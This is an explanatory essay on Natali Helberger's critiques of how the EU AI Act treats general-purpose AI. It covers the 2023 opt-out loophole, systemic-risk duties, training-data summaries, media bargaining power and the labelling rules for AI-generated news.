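# Natali Helberger on general-purpose AI in the final EU AI Act

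## The 2023 criticisms and the law adopted in 2024

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties depend on what an AI system is for, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. That design became harder to apply when ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared while the EU was still negotiating the text. One early critic was Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam and a board member of its Institute for Information Law (IViR). She co-founded the AI, Media & Democracy Lab and is scientific director of AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values in the algorithmic society. The Dutch government funds AlgoSoc, according to PublicSpaces' *Natali Helberger*.

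### The February 2023 essay

Less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who works on communication and computer science at Northwestern University, asked in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) whether the draft law's approach to risk still fitted this kind of technology. The draft already defined general-purpose AI and left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules would apply. It was also still changing. A week earlier, the European Parliament had reportedly proposed adding deep fakes and AI-written text that readers could mistake for a person's to the high-risk list.

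Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this missed what was new. The draft was designed for systems built to do a particular job in a particular setting. A generative system has no such purpose or setting, and almost anyone can use it because it takes ordinary language and returns ordinary text, sound or pictures. They attributed part of this versatility to the training data, which for ChatGPT came to 300 billion words, including personal data, policy documents, news reporting and literature. They identified three problems arising from the lack of a specific purpose and the scale of use.

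The first was sorting. Under the draft, the purpose that the provider had in mind decided the category. A system intended for one of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas, was high-risk, and nearly everything else carried no duties, apart from some transparency rules for chatbots and deep fakes. But the provider of a general-purpose system does not pick the use. Its professional customers do, and consumers create some of the risks as well. The draft's Article 4b tried to deal with this by covering systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems, a phrase that allowed two readings:

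- On the narrow reading, the duties start only once somebody uses the system in a high-risk area. Helberger and Diakopoulos considered this too late, because any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully used content in the model would by then have spread into a great many products.
- On the broad reading, every generative system is high-risk, since nobody can rule out a high-risk use. They saw a serious danger of over-regulation there.

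Article 4c of the draft also let a provider opt out of the high-risk provisions by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. A company could sell a language model with a notice forbidding its use in recruitment and every other listed area, and it would then have none of the high-risk duties, including those on data quality. If an employer screened job applicants with the model anyway, nobody would have had to check it for that purpose, and the draft left unclear what the employer owed the people it rejected. Helberger and Diakopoulos called the provider's incentive to deal with safety early "potentially close to zero". This is probably the essay's most effective point. A company has little reason to change how it builds its model if it can avoid the duties by adding a sentence to a manual, and that holds even if one doubts the essay's broader claims about how novel the technology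 was.

They proposed giving general-purpose AI its own "general-risk" category instead of fitting it into the existing ones, much as chatbots and deep fakes already had theirs. Providers would have duties from the start of development, and those duties would also differ in content from the draft's. The draft's data rules dealt mainly with completeness, accuracy and bias, but the mass collection of training material raised what they called extraction fairness, the question of whether it is lawful and right to exploit people's work on a large scale without their knowledge, permission, credit or pay.

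A second difficulty was that the risks were hard to predict. ChatGPT had gained 100 million active users within months, and society was only starting to find out how people would use it. Parliament's amendments treated inauthentic content as the main danger, but Helberger and Diakopoulos listed others that have little to do with authenticity, such as factual mistakes, overreliance on ChatGPT for legal advice, cybersecurity problems and regulators overwhelmed by the number of cases. They thought it was wrong to write current guesses into Annex III, which is hard to amend. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, obliges very large platforms and search engines to examine their own systems regularly for harm to fundamental rights and society. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested that providers of very large generative models could have a comparable duty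 to monitor and reduce such risks.

The DSA's platform duty covers actual and foreseeable effects, so a provider assessing a new model before release could miss the same risks as a legislator drawing up a list. But the duty requires the provider to assess the risks again once people are using the product, without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

The third problem was private ordering, in which companies make the rules through contracts, terms of use and instructions. If the law cannot define a system's purpose in advance, the agreement between provider and customer will. That agreement also divides responsibilities between them. A business customer may need the provider's help to meet its own duties on data quality or human oversight, and the provider depends on customers to report problems. OpenAI was already imposing extra obligations on customers in areas it considered "greater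 risk", including healthcare, therapy, finance and news, not all of which were on the Act's list. The terms for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited defamation, harassment and medical advice, going well beyond the practices the Act would ban.

Helberger and Diakopoulos called such terms useful for building responsible habits but objected to leaving them unsupervised, because the provider knows more than the customer, usually has more bargaining power, and has a reason to push liability onto the customer. A patchwork of company rules could also undo the legal certainty that the Act was supposed to bring. Yet the draft did not require instructions to be fair or even good, and it hardly mentioned end users.

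The essay's requests come down to four:

1. a general-risk category for general-purpose AI, with its own duties from the design stage;
2. regular monitoring and mitigation of systemic risk by the providers of very large models, modelled on Article 34 of the DSA;
3. public scrutiny of whether contract terms and instructions are fair, adequate and of good quality;
4. attention to extraction fairness.

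Helberger and Diakopoulos raised the fourth request as an illustration of the first, but a legislator could grant either without the other. The first is also the least detailed. They said the new duties should cover data quality and extraction fairness, but did not specify what else to include or whether a small developer's general-purpose model should be subject to the same duties as OpenAI's. Only the second request distinguishes by size.

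### What the EU adopted

The final Act kept the pyramid of risk classes. As the European Commission's *AI Act* sets it out, there are four levels:

- unacceptable risk, which means a ban (on social scoring, for example);
- high risk, which brings the strict duties and covers uses such as exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring;
- limited risk, where the main duty is transparency;
- minimal or no risk.

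Beside the pyramid, legislators added a separate Chapter V for general-purpose AI models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives a reason for the new chapter that is close to the essay's own: the risk depends on context, so general-purpose AI does not fit into any single risk class. Chapter V puts duties on every provider of such a model and further duties on providers of the most capable ones, which may carry systemic risk. The Act uses this term for a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 50 adds labelling duties for chatbots and synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated). The Act provides for codes of practice for both sets of rules. These are voluntary documents that companies can follow to help show that they meet their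 duties.

Who has which obligations under the Act depends on two distinctions. Suppose a newspaper wants a chatbot that answers readers' questions about its archive, and pays a technology company for access to a large language model. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the language model is a general-purpose AI model because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into many products. The technology company is the model's provider because it developed the model and put it on the market. The chatbot, the product built around the model, is an AI system.

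If the newspaper builds the chatbot, or pays a contractor to build it, and launches it under its own name, the newspaper becomes a provider too, though of the system and not of the model. It is also the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. Had it licensed a finished chatbot that a software firm sells under the firm's own brand, the firm would be the provider and the newspaper only the deployer. Readers who type in questions for their own interest are neither. (An archive tool may be too narrow to count as a general-purpose AI *system*, which must be able to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT plainly can.)

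The split matters because, as IAPP points out, Chapter V covers models and leaves general-purpose systems to the rest of the Act. Those rules still rely on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Assessment under the high-risk uses in Annex III therefore still starts from a text the company writes itself, which is where Helberger and Diakopoulos saw the problem.

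### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The EU set different start dates for different parts of the Act and then, in July 2026, moved several of them. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first bans apply |
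| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies; Commission enforcement against model providers begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material applies; the grace period for marking synthetic content ends |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) apply |

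Model providers therefore had binding duties for a year before anyone could fine them. The original text, available as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied Chapter V from August 2025 but delayed Article 101, the provision on fines for model providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require risk mitigation, have a model withdrawn and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and plans to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

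The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital rules. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It delayed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and a year for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply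 by August 2030.

In 2023 the high-risk regime was the centre of the law and of the essay's complaint about sorting. Because of the delay, it does not yet apply to anyone as of December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models does apply, and the Omnibus did not change its substantive duties.

The Omnibus gave providers of existing generative systems a short extension on the Article 50(2) duty to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form. Under the new Article 111(4), printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems had no grace period, and the other labelling duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, took effect in August for all systems. The December deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new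 systems.

Some of the other amendments relate more directly to the 2023 requests. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. For AI built into these platforms and search engines, the recitals make the DSA's risk assessments the first point of entry. The instrument that Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted to copy is therefore now used directly, but only where a designated platform or search engine is involved. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve codes of practice through an implementing act, on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect.

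A narrower form of the 2023 draft's opt-out has also survived. Under Article 25, a company that turns another provider's system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's role, and the original provider must help it. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider that breaches this duty can now be fined. But the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces still exempts an original provider that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The exemption covers only the duty to cooperate, while the 2023 draft's covered all the high-risk duties, but a company can still obtain it by adding a sentence to its own documents.

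## General-purpose models, systemic risk and training data

Article 53 sets out the duties of all model providers, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Open-source models, which anyone may download, use and modify, are partly exempt from Article 53 unless they carry systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
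| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model testing, Article 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
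| Reporting of serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model has specific characteristics that rule out systemic risk. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the size of the training data, the model's autonomy and its number of users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites an estimate of about 25 models above the threshold. The maximum fine is €15 million if that is more than 3% of the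 provider's turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### What the lower tier leaves out

In *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, an expert opinion for the Swiss Federal Media Commission, Helberger (2024) objects mainly that the Act does not require providers of ordinary models to test them or to identify and reduce their risks. The final Act also leaves out Article 28b(4)(b) of Parliament's June 2023 text, which would have required providers to train and design generative models with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law.

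These rules affect media companies differently depending on their role. The few that train their own models, such as Bloomberg, have only the light duties of Article 53. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model receives documentation that may help it judge the model's reliability, if the documentation is detailed enough and the company has people who can interpret it. A newspaper that licenses a finished writing assistant gets the least help. It cannot infer from the model's compliance with the Act that the developer used lawful training data or tested for harm to audiences.

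Helberger makes an exception for the very largest models. This is correct for testing but less convincing for lawful data, because the copyright policy and public summary requirements are the same in both tiers and Article 55 adds no separate check of the training material.

### Could light rules backfire?

The EU kept the lower tier light partly to help European AI developers compete. Helberger suggests that this could have the opposite effect. She makes the argument in a single sentence, but it needs four steps:

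1. The Act requires testing and risk mitigation only for models with systemic risk.
2. Those models are therefore potentially more reliable than the rest.
3. Customers looking for a trustworthy model will prefer them.
4. The European developers that the light rules were meant to help are in the lower tier, so they lose customers to larger rivals.

Article 55 does not require a developer below the threshold to test its model, but the developer can still do so and publish the results, and has a commercial reason to if customers care. Customers may trust voluntary tests less, though, because the AI Office cannot enforce Article 55 against that developer.

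Compulsory testing may not make a model more reliable for a newsroom. Article 55 deals with large-scale risks, and a model could pass such an assessment and still garble a news story. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, reports a test by 22 public broadcasters in which 45% of AI answers had at least one significant problem, such as invented content or faulty sourcing. Systemic-risk testing is not designed to find these everyday errors. The broadcasters' test did not compare the Act's two tiers, so it cannot show which models are better.

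The step about customers has the least support. Helberger offers no procurement data for it, and notes elsewhere in the opinion that small media organisations without large legal departments can find it very difficult to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Such a buyer might use the legal duty as a shortcut for that judgement. But it might also be unaware of the duty, or be put off by the official list of models "with systemic risk" that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. The 2026 study found other reasons for buyers' choices: small newsrooms often rely on Big Tech's tools because they lack the resources for anything else, while larger ones often choose them over open-source options for strategic reasons.

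There is good evidence that politicians wanted to protect European firms. Ebers (2024) reports in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. But a European company that catches up with the leading developers will probably cross the threshold too, unless the Commission raises it. Any disadvantage would then fall mainly on companies that stay small. Helberger's mechanism is plausible, but it would probably add little to the advantages the largest companies already have.

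### Systemic risk in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Helberger thinks Article 55 of the AI Act echoes the DSA duty that she and Diakopoulos had wanted to copy. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

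Helberger thinks this wording could cover the media in two ways. Freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination are fundamental rights, and "society" could include the media and public communication. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, also mention democratic processes.

The DSA is more explicit about the media. Carey notes that it does not define systemic risk, but its Article 34 lists the risks that platforms must examine, including effects on freedom of expression, media pluralism, civic discourse and elections. Platforms can therefore hardly leave the media out of their assessments. Model providers have more room to do so, especially because the AI Act requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Mass-producing false news stories doesn't require a frontier model, so a provider could argue that this harm falls outside the Act's definition.

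The two laws also select companies differently. The DSA's duty starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, whereas the AI Act's criterion is mainly a model's capability, with the number of users as one indicator among several. The DSA's criterion is arguably better for public debate, since a modest model in a popular news app may influence more people than a powerful model with few users. Helberger also points out a gap in the AI Act, which, unlike the DSA, gives researchers no right of access to data. Outsiders who want to check a provider's risk assessment therefore depend largely on the company's cooperation.

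### Ebers and Carey on the model category

Helberger wants duties to reach further down, while Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, doubts that the category belongs in a risk-based law at all. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both depend on what people use a system for, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. Ebers concludes that nobody can specify or quantify its systemic risk in the way the rest of the Act assumes, and that Article 3(65) gives providers no guidance on what to look for. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported Ebers's paper, which he describes as independent research.

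Ebers also objects to the threshold because risk depends on context, model architecture and training quality as well as computation, because models below the threshold can be just as risky as larger ones, and because the number was a political compromise.

The objections to the threshold are stronger than the general objection. The definition takes some account of likelihood, because it refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In 2023 Helberger and Diakopoulos also drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a fixed purpose. They argued that duties should begin with the developer, because a newspaper that licenses a chatbot, for example, can neither see nor repair unlawful training data. Regulating applications, as Ebers prefers, does not deal with that case. But Helberger does not explain how a small developer should test for uses it cannot foresee, which a general duty to test would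 have to settle.

Ebers would keep the category. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks, and Ebers wants it to do this using real-world evidence and a common method for identifying systemic risks. Helberger could accept all of this, but it would not require providers to test ordinary models.

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, agrees that general-purpose AI needs regulation but argues that the concept of "systemic risk" makes the law permanently uncertain. One reason is that the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best existing models, so the standard moves with every major release, and Annex XIII gives no method for weighing its indicators. The Commission can individually designate models below the threshold, so Carey goes too far in saying that the Act assumes they cannot pose systemic risk. But developers still cannot tell from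 the text which risks they have to control.

According to Carey, the people who settle that question, including model providers through the code of practice and technical standards, are likely to favour risks that engineers can measure. This is a problem for Helberger's hopeful reading of the definition, because the wording, though broad enough to include freedom of expression, is so vague that a provider could give that freedom little attention.

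Carey also criticizes the split between models and systems. A company that builds a popular chatbot on a model with systemic risk may have only transparency duties itself, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk, and the high-risk rules have been postponed and do not apply yet. However, Carey warns that heavier duties for companies that build on others' models could overburden small firms.

### Training data and the summary template

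EU copyright law lets AI developers copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, in which case they need a licence. A publisher that has opted out still has to find out whether a developer used its articles. Article 53 addresses this with the copyright policy, which must include a way to recognise opt-outs, and the public summary of training content. (Helberger's opinion cites the policy as Article 52(1)(c), but in the final law it is Article 53(1)(c).)

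When Helberger wrote in September 2024, the AI Office had not yet issued the template for the summary, and she thought a lot would depend on the level of detail it required. A summary that mentioned only "public web data" would be useless to a publisher. A detailed one could help rights holders and expose breaches of data protection law or the use of biased or unlawful datasets. It would therefore partly meet the 2023 demand for extraction fairness, although disclosure alone does not secure permission or payment.

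The European Commission published the template in July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Providers must describe their public and private datasets, scraped material, user data and synthetic data. The business news site PYMNTS reports that they must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data collected, or the top 5% if they are small or medium-sized companies. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* says they can disclose less about licensed data.

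This only partly addresses Helberger's concern. A national newspaper with a large online archive will probably find its domain on the list, while a small local outlet may not. Even a listed publisher learns only that the developer scraped its site, not which articles it took. The limited disclosure for licensed data also reveals little about the deals between publishers and AI companies that Helberger had criticised as opaque.

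Early compliance was poor among major providers. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so a missing summary was not always a breach. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came out after the duty began, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of their training data.

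Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents they found on up to 242 points each. Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The weakest document, which accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4, got a D and an F, though Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act. In one answer about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote only that it follows the relevant laws. Five documents are a small sample, and the developers who publish first are probably the most willing. Still, the results are some evidence against the backfire argument, because they show that small developers can offer customers something that larger rivals do not.

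By August 2026 the large companies had published summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes those from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but says they were very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab's later *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries, and the AI Office is now investigating compliance.

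### Bargaining power of the media

Knowing that an AI company used its work does not give a publisher bargaining power. In 2024, Helberger described a sector in which some media professionals thought that training on their content would make models more accurate and representative, while others feared for their copyright and income. A few large organisations could sue, as the *New York Times* did, or sign licensing deals, and she warned of a growing gap between them and everyone else. People in the field were discussing collective solutions, but she wrote that the Act "does neither enable nor encourage those".

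In the 2026 Council of Europe study, Helberger and colleagues look beyond copyright. They consider it unlikely that smaller outlets and independent journalists will get equal treatment or pay, although they call the effects on media pluralism theoretical for now. They cite a test in which eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to identify the right article, publisher or link, and licensing agreements did not guarantee correct citation. Publishers that sell their archives may also be helping to build products that replace them. These publishers depend on the same few technology companies for AI tools and cloud services, and a better price for training data would not change that.

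Collective bargaining is developing outside the AI Act. The Reuters Institute reports that publishers have begun to negotiate jointly through national organisations and international coalitions. The Data Tank, a non-profit, listed Helberger among the speakers for *Strengthening Media's Bargaining Power over Generative AI*, its online panel on what EU policy should do next for small and medium-sized media.

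Existing copyright law is a weak basis for this. The EU's special right for press publishers imposes no duty to negotiate or pay, and it took competition measures to get Google to negotiate in France, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox*. National governments may now be able to do more. On 12 May 2026 the EU's Court of Justice upheld their right to impose duties on platforms concerning negotiation, transparency and payment, according to Paperjam's *Publishers have won a battle*. The ruling concerns online platforms, so it does not automatically give publishers a claim against AI model developers.

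Media organisations could also help build the models. The research centre imec names the Dutch project GPT-NL as one of a few European initiatives that show how media organisations can earn money from their archives when the partners agree on licensing and revenue sharing from the start. Most European projects still treat media organisations as data suppliers or future customers rather than as co-owners.

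## Labelling AI-generated content

Article 53 covers what goes into a model. Article 50 covers what people receive from the finished product, and it applies to systems in every risk class. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reprint most of its wording as the basis for their voluntary code. Four of the duties concern chatbots and synthetic content:

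| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | No notice where this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect its origin | Quality of the marking only as far as technically feasible |
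| Article 50(4), deepfakes | Deployers | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Article 50(4), text | Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text | No disclosure after human review or editorial control, if somebody holds editorial responsibility |

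The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone required to inform people must do so clearly, no later than when those people first encounter the system or the content.

### One news article, with and without an editor

Suppose a regional newspaper has a language model write an article about the city council's vote on a new tram line. If an editor reads the draft and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, readers need not learn that AI was involved, even if the model wrote every sentence. If the newspaper's software publishes the draft automatically and nobody reads it first, the newspaper has to label the article. (It might still argue that its general control over the website is enough, because the Act asks for human review *or* editorial control.)

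Newspapers normally have editors who review and take responsibility for what they publish, so the exemption covers most of it. Advertising and entertainment probably fall outside the text rule. This is why Helberger called the practical relevance of Article 50(4) for the media "symbolic at best". The rule applies to text that informs the public, but it exempts the organisations whose main job is to inform the public. It mostly affects publishers without editors, such as fully automated news sites.

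Her verdict is fair for text but too broad for pictures and sound. If the newspaper illustrates the article with a realistic AI image of councillors shouting at each other, it has to label the image even if an editor approved it, because the deepfake rule has no editorial exemption. The provider of the AI system also has to mark the text and the image in machine-readable form. A detection tool might therefore recognise the edited article as AI-written even though readers see no label.

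### Helberger's wider objections

Helberger points out in the expert opinion that people object to synthetic content for different reasons. They may fear being misled about who wrote something, doubt its quality, suspect an attempt to manipulate them, or find automated communication disrespectful. Lawmakers responded to all of these concerns with transparency, which she doubts can address them.

One difficulty is that people and AI systems both make mistakes, so readers cannot tell from a label on the tram article whether its cost figures are right. The 2026 code's drafters accept this limit. They write that disclosure is meant to inform people about the content's artificial origin and not about its trustworthiness, which is a modest aim that a label can achieve.

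Enforcement is harder because people who want to deceive, whom Helberger considers the most serious threat, have no reason to comply unless somebody can detect what they did. Honest publishers already have a reason to disclose their use of AI, since they want to keep their audience's trust.

Providers that sign the code must generally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in the file, and a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and very short text gets neither. Providers must offer free detection tools, but they may restrict the text tool to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results can mislead. The drafters did not consider forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI after somebody has removed the marks, mature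 enough to meet the Act's standard.

A newsroom might therefore detect a propagandist's images if they were made with a compliant commercial generator. It would be much less likely to detect AI-generated text, or content from an open-source model whose user had disabled the marking. Helberger's objection still holds for the people she worries about most. However, the marks could help platforms find synthetic content in bulk, which the DSA may require the largest platforms to do as part of managing their risks.

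She also objects to treating synthetic content in general as low risk, which she calls "undifferentiated and misleading". A synthetic voice reading the weather and a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from an election come under the same transparency rules. She asks whether some uses should count as high-risk, for example in elections or where the intention is to mislead. Legislators have since banned sexual deepfakes, but the rules still don't distinguish most other harmful uses from harmless ones.

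### What Dutch readers wanted

In *AI-generated journalism* (2024), Piasecki, Morosoli, Helberger and Laurens Naudts compared Article 50 with what news readers want. They ran an experiment with 227 of the 1,448 people in a Dutch survey, for which a polling company used quotas for age, gender and education.

Each participant saw one of four versions of a news headline. The headline was about either a private donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration, and a label attributed the article to either a human journalist or AI. Participants then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and the researchers counted ratings of 5 or more as agreement.

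Most respondents (60.3%) would feel manipulated if they read AI-written news without being told, while 21.5% disagreed. The answers did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the wish to be told did not seem to depend on the topic. The label did not significantly change whether people would share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading.

That second finding needs some caution because the statistical tests covered about 50 people per group, too few to rule out moderate effects. The study's appendix also reports one effect on trust, for the immigration headline, where people trusted both the source and the information less when the label named AI. The main text's claim that labelling seems to have no direct effect on trustworthiness is therefore too reassuring for political news.

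Piasecki and colleagues also conclude that readers want more than information, above all the ability to filter out articles from a given source, report them or complain to the news organisation. The evidence for this is weaker. They describe average scores of 3.85 for filtering and 3.90 for reporting as moderately high agreement because they treat 3 as the midpoint of the scale. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, and the average participant leaned slightly against both. A sizeable minority, 38.1%, did want to be able to complain. Only 29.9% wanted additional information about how the news was produced, while 45.4% did not.

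They argue that the editorial exemption runs against readers' interests and should be read narrowly. A newspaper should have to disclose AI use unless a journalist has transformed the text so thoroughly that it no longer counts as AI-generated, and paraphrasing would not be enough. Using AI only for research would not require a label. They would also prefer all AI-written news to be labelled, because it is hard to say in advance which subjects are of public interest.

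The survey is stronger evidence for a general duty to disclose than for this reading of the exemption. Participants were asked about news "written by AI instead of a human journalist", with no mention of an editor. Some of the 60.3% might not mind if they knew an editor had checked the article and was responsible for it.

Piasecki and colleagues make a better argument about the rule's purpose. If the text rule is meant to help readers judge an article, a bare label contains too little information. If it is meant to help them exercise rights, the Act gives them hardly any beyond a right to complain to an authority about breaches of the Act. The remaining possibility is that the rule protects a moral right to know when a machine wrote a text, but it is hard to see why an editor's approval should cancel that right. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is accountability, since somebody is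 answerable for an edited article, but the Act does not make that aim clear.

### Would stricter rules regulate journalism?

Agnes Stenbom gave the media industry's perspective at a panel with Helberger, Morosoli and Diakopoulos in April 2024, and warned against very detailed rules on what newsrooms tell their readers. According to AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024), she thought such rules might come too close to regulating journalism and dictating how media organisations work. She wanted the industry to keep some responsibility for itself, partly because legislation is slow. But she did not want it to use its light obligations as an excuse, and called on media organisations to work out good practice together.

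Her warning applies to the proposal by Piasecki and colleagues, although the panel took place before they published their study. To decide whether a journalist had "sufficiently transformed" a text, an authority would have to compare the AI's draft with the published article and judge the editing. A duty to label all AI-written news would intrude less, because the authority would only need to know whether AI wrote the text. Helberger recognises the underlying concern in her expert opinion, where she cites the media's long tradition of self-regulation and freedom from state interference as a reason against special rules for the sector.

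### Elections

Elections are the only area of public communication in which the Act lists AI as high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Helberger and de Vreese (2024) saw promise in this in *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, a commentary published during the European Parliament elections. The high-risk duties would go further than the voluntary accord that most major AI companies had just signed to limit deceptive election content. For example, providers would have to manage risks such as campaigns that discourage people from voting, and check training data for bias.

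Their criticism concerns who has to do this work. If a political party buys a tool that a developer sells for campaigning, the developer has most of the duties. But if the party uses ChatGPT, whose terms of use prohibited campaigning when they wrote, the party would take over the provider's duties under Article 25. The prohibition would also free OpenAI from having to help.

A political party can reasonably be expected to watch for harm from its own campaign, but it cannot check or repair the training data of a model that another company built. Helberger and de Vreese call the result unfair and warn that it could widen the gap between rich and poor parties. The 2023 opt-out raised the same problem for employers.

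The entry also exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign's administration and logistics. In the expert opinion, Helberger draws on her work with de Vreese to argue for reading this exemption narrowly. A chatbot that advises a campaign team to spread fear, or software that matches AI-written messages to groups of voters, can do as much damage as a system that communicates with voters directly. The exemption's examples support her because they are all administrative, but its general wording could also cover strategic tools. Labelling is no substitute here, since voters never see the strategic advice.

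How much this matters depends partly on how much influence AI has. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay concluded in 2025 that people had overestimated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections. Helberger and de Vreese themselves described the headlines of the time as alarmist and thought that the attention to a last-minute viral deepfake distracted from other uses of AI. Simon and Altay's finding weakens the case for placing heavy duties on small parties, though it covers only one election year and the AI systems available then. It is less relevant to the complaint about fairness, because an unfair division of duties is a problem whatever the size of the risk. The high-risk rules have been postponed and will not apply to any election before December 2027.

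### The 2026 transparency code

Article 50 does not specify what a label should look like. The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write a code of practice on labelling. Helberger took part in the consultation together with Marilu Miotto of the University of Rotterdam and Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam.

In *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2 on Disclosure* (November 2025), Helberger, Miotto and Cools asked the drafters to decide what labelling is for before deciding how to design it. A standard label may be enough to flag synthetic content. Helping people judge the content requires more information, such as what the AI did and which data it used. Giving them some power over their news also requires rights, such as the right to filter out AI-written articles or complain about them.

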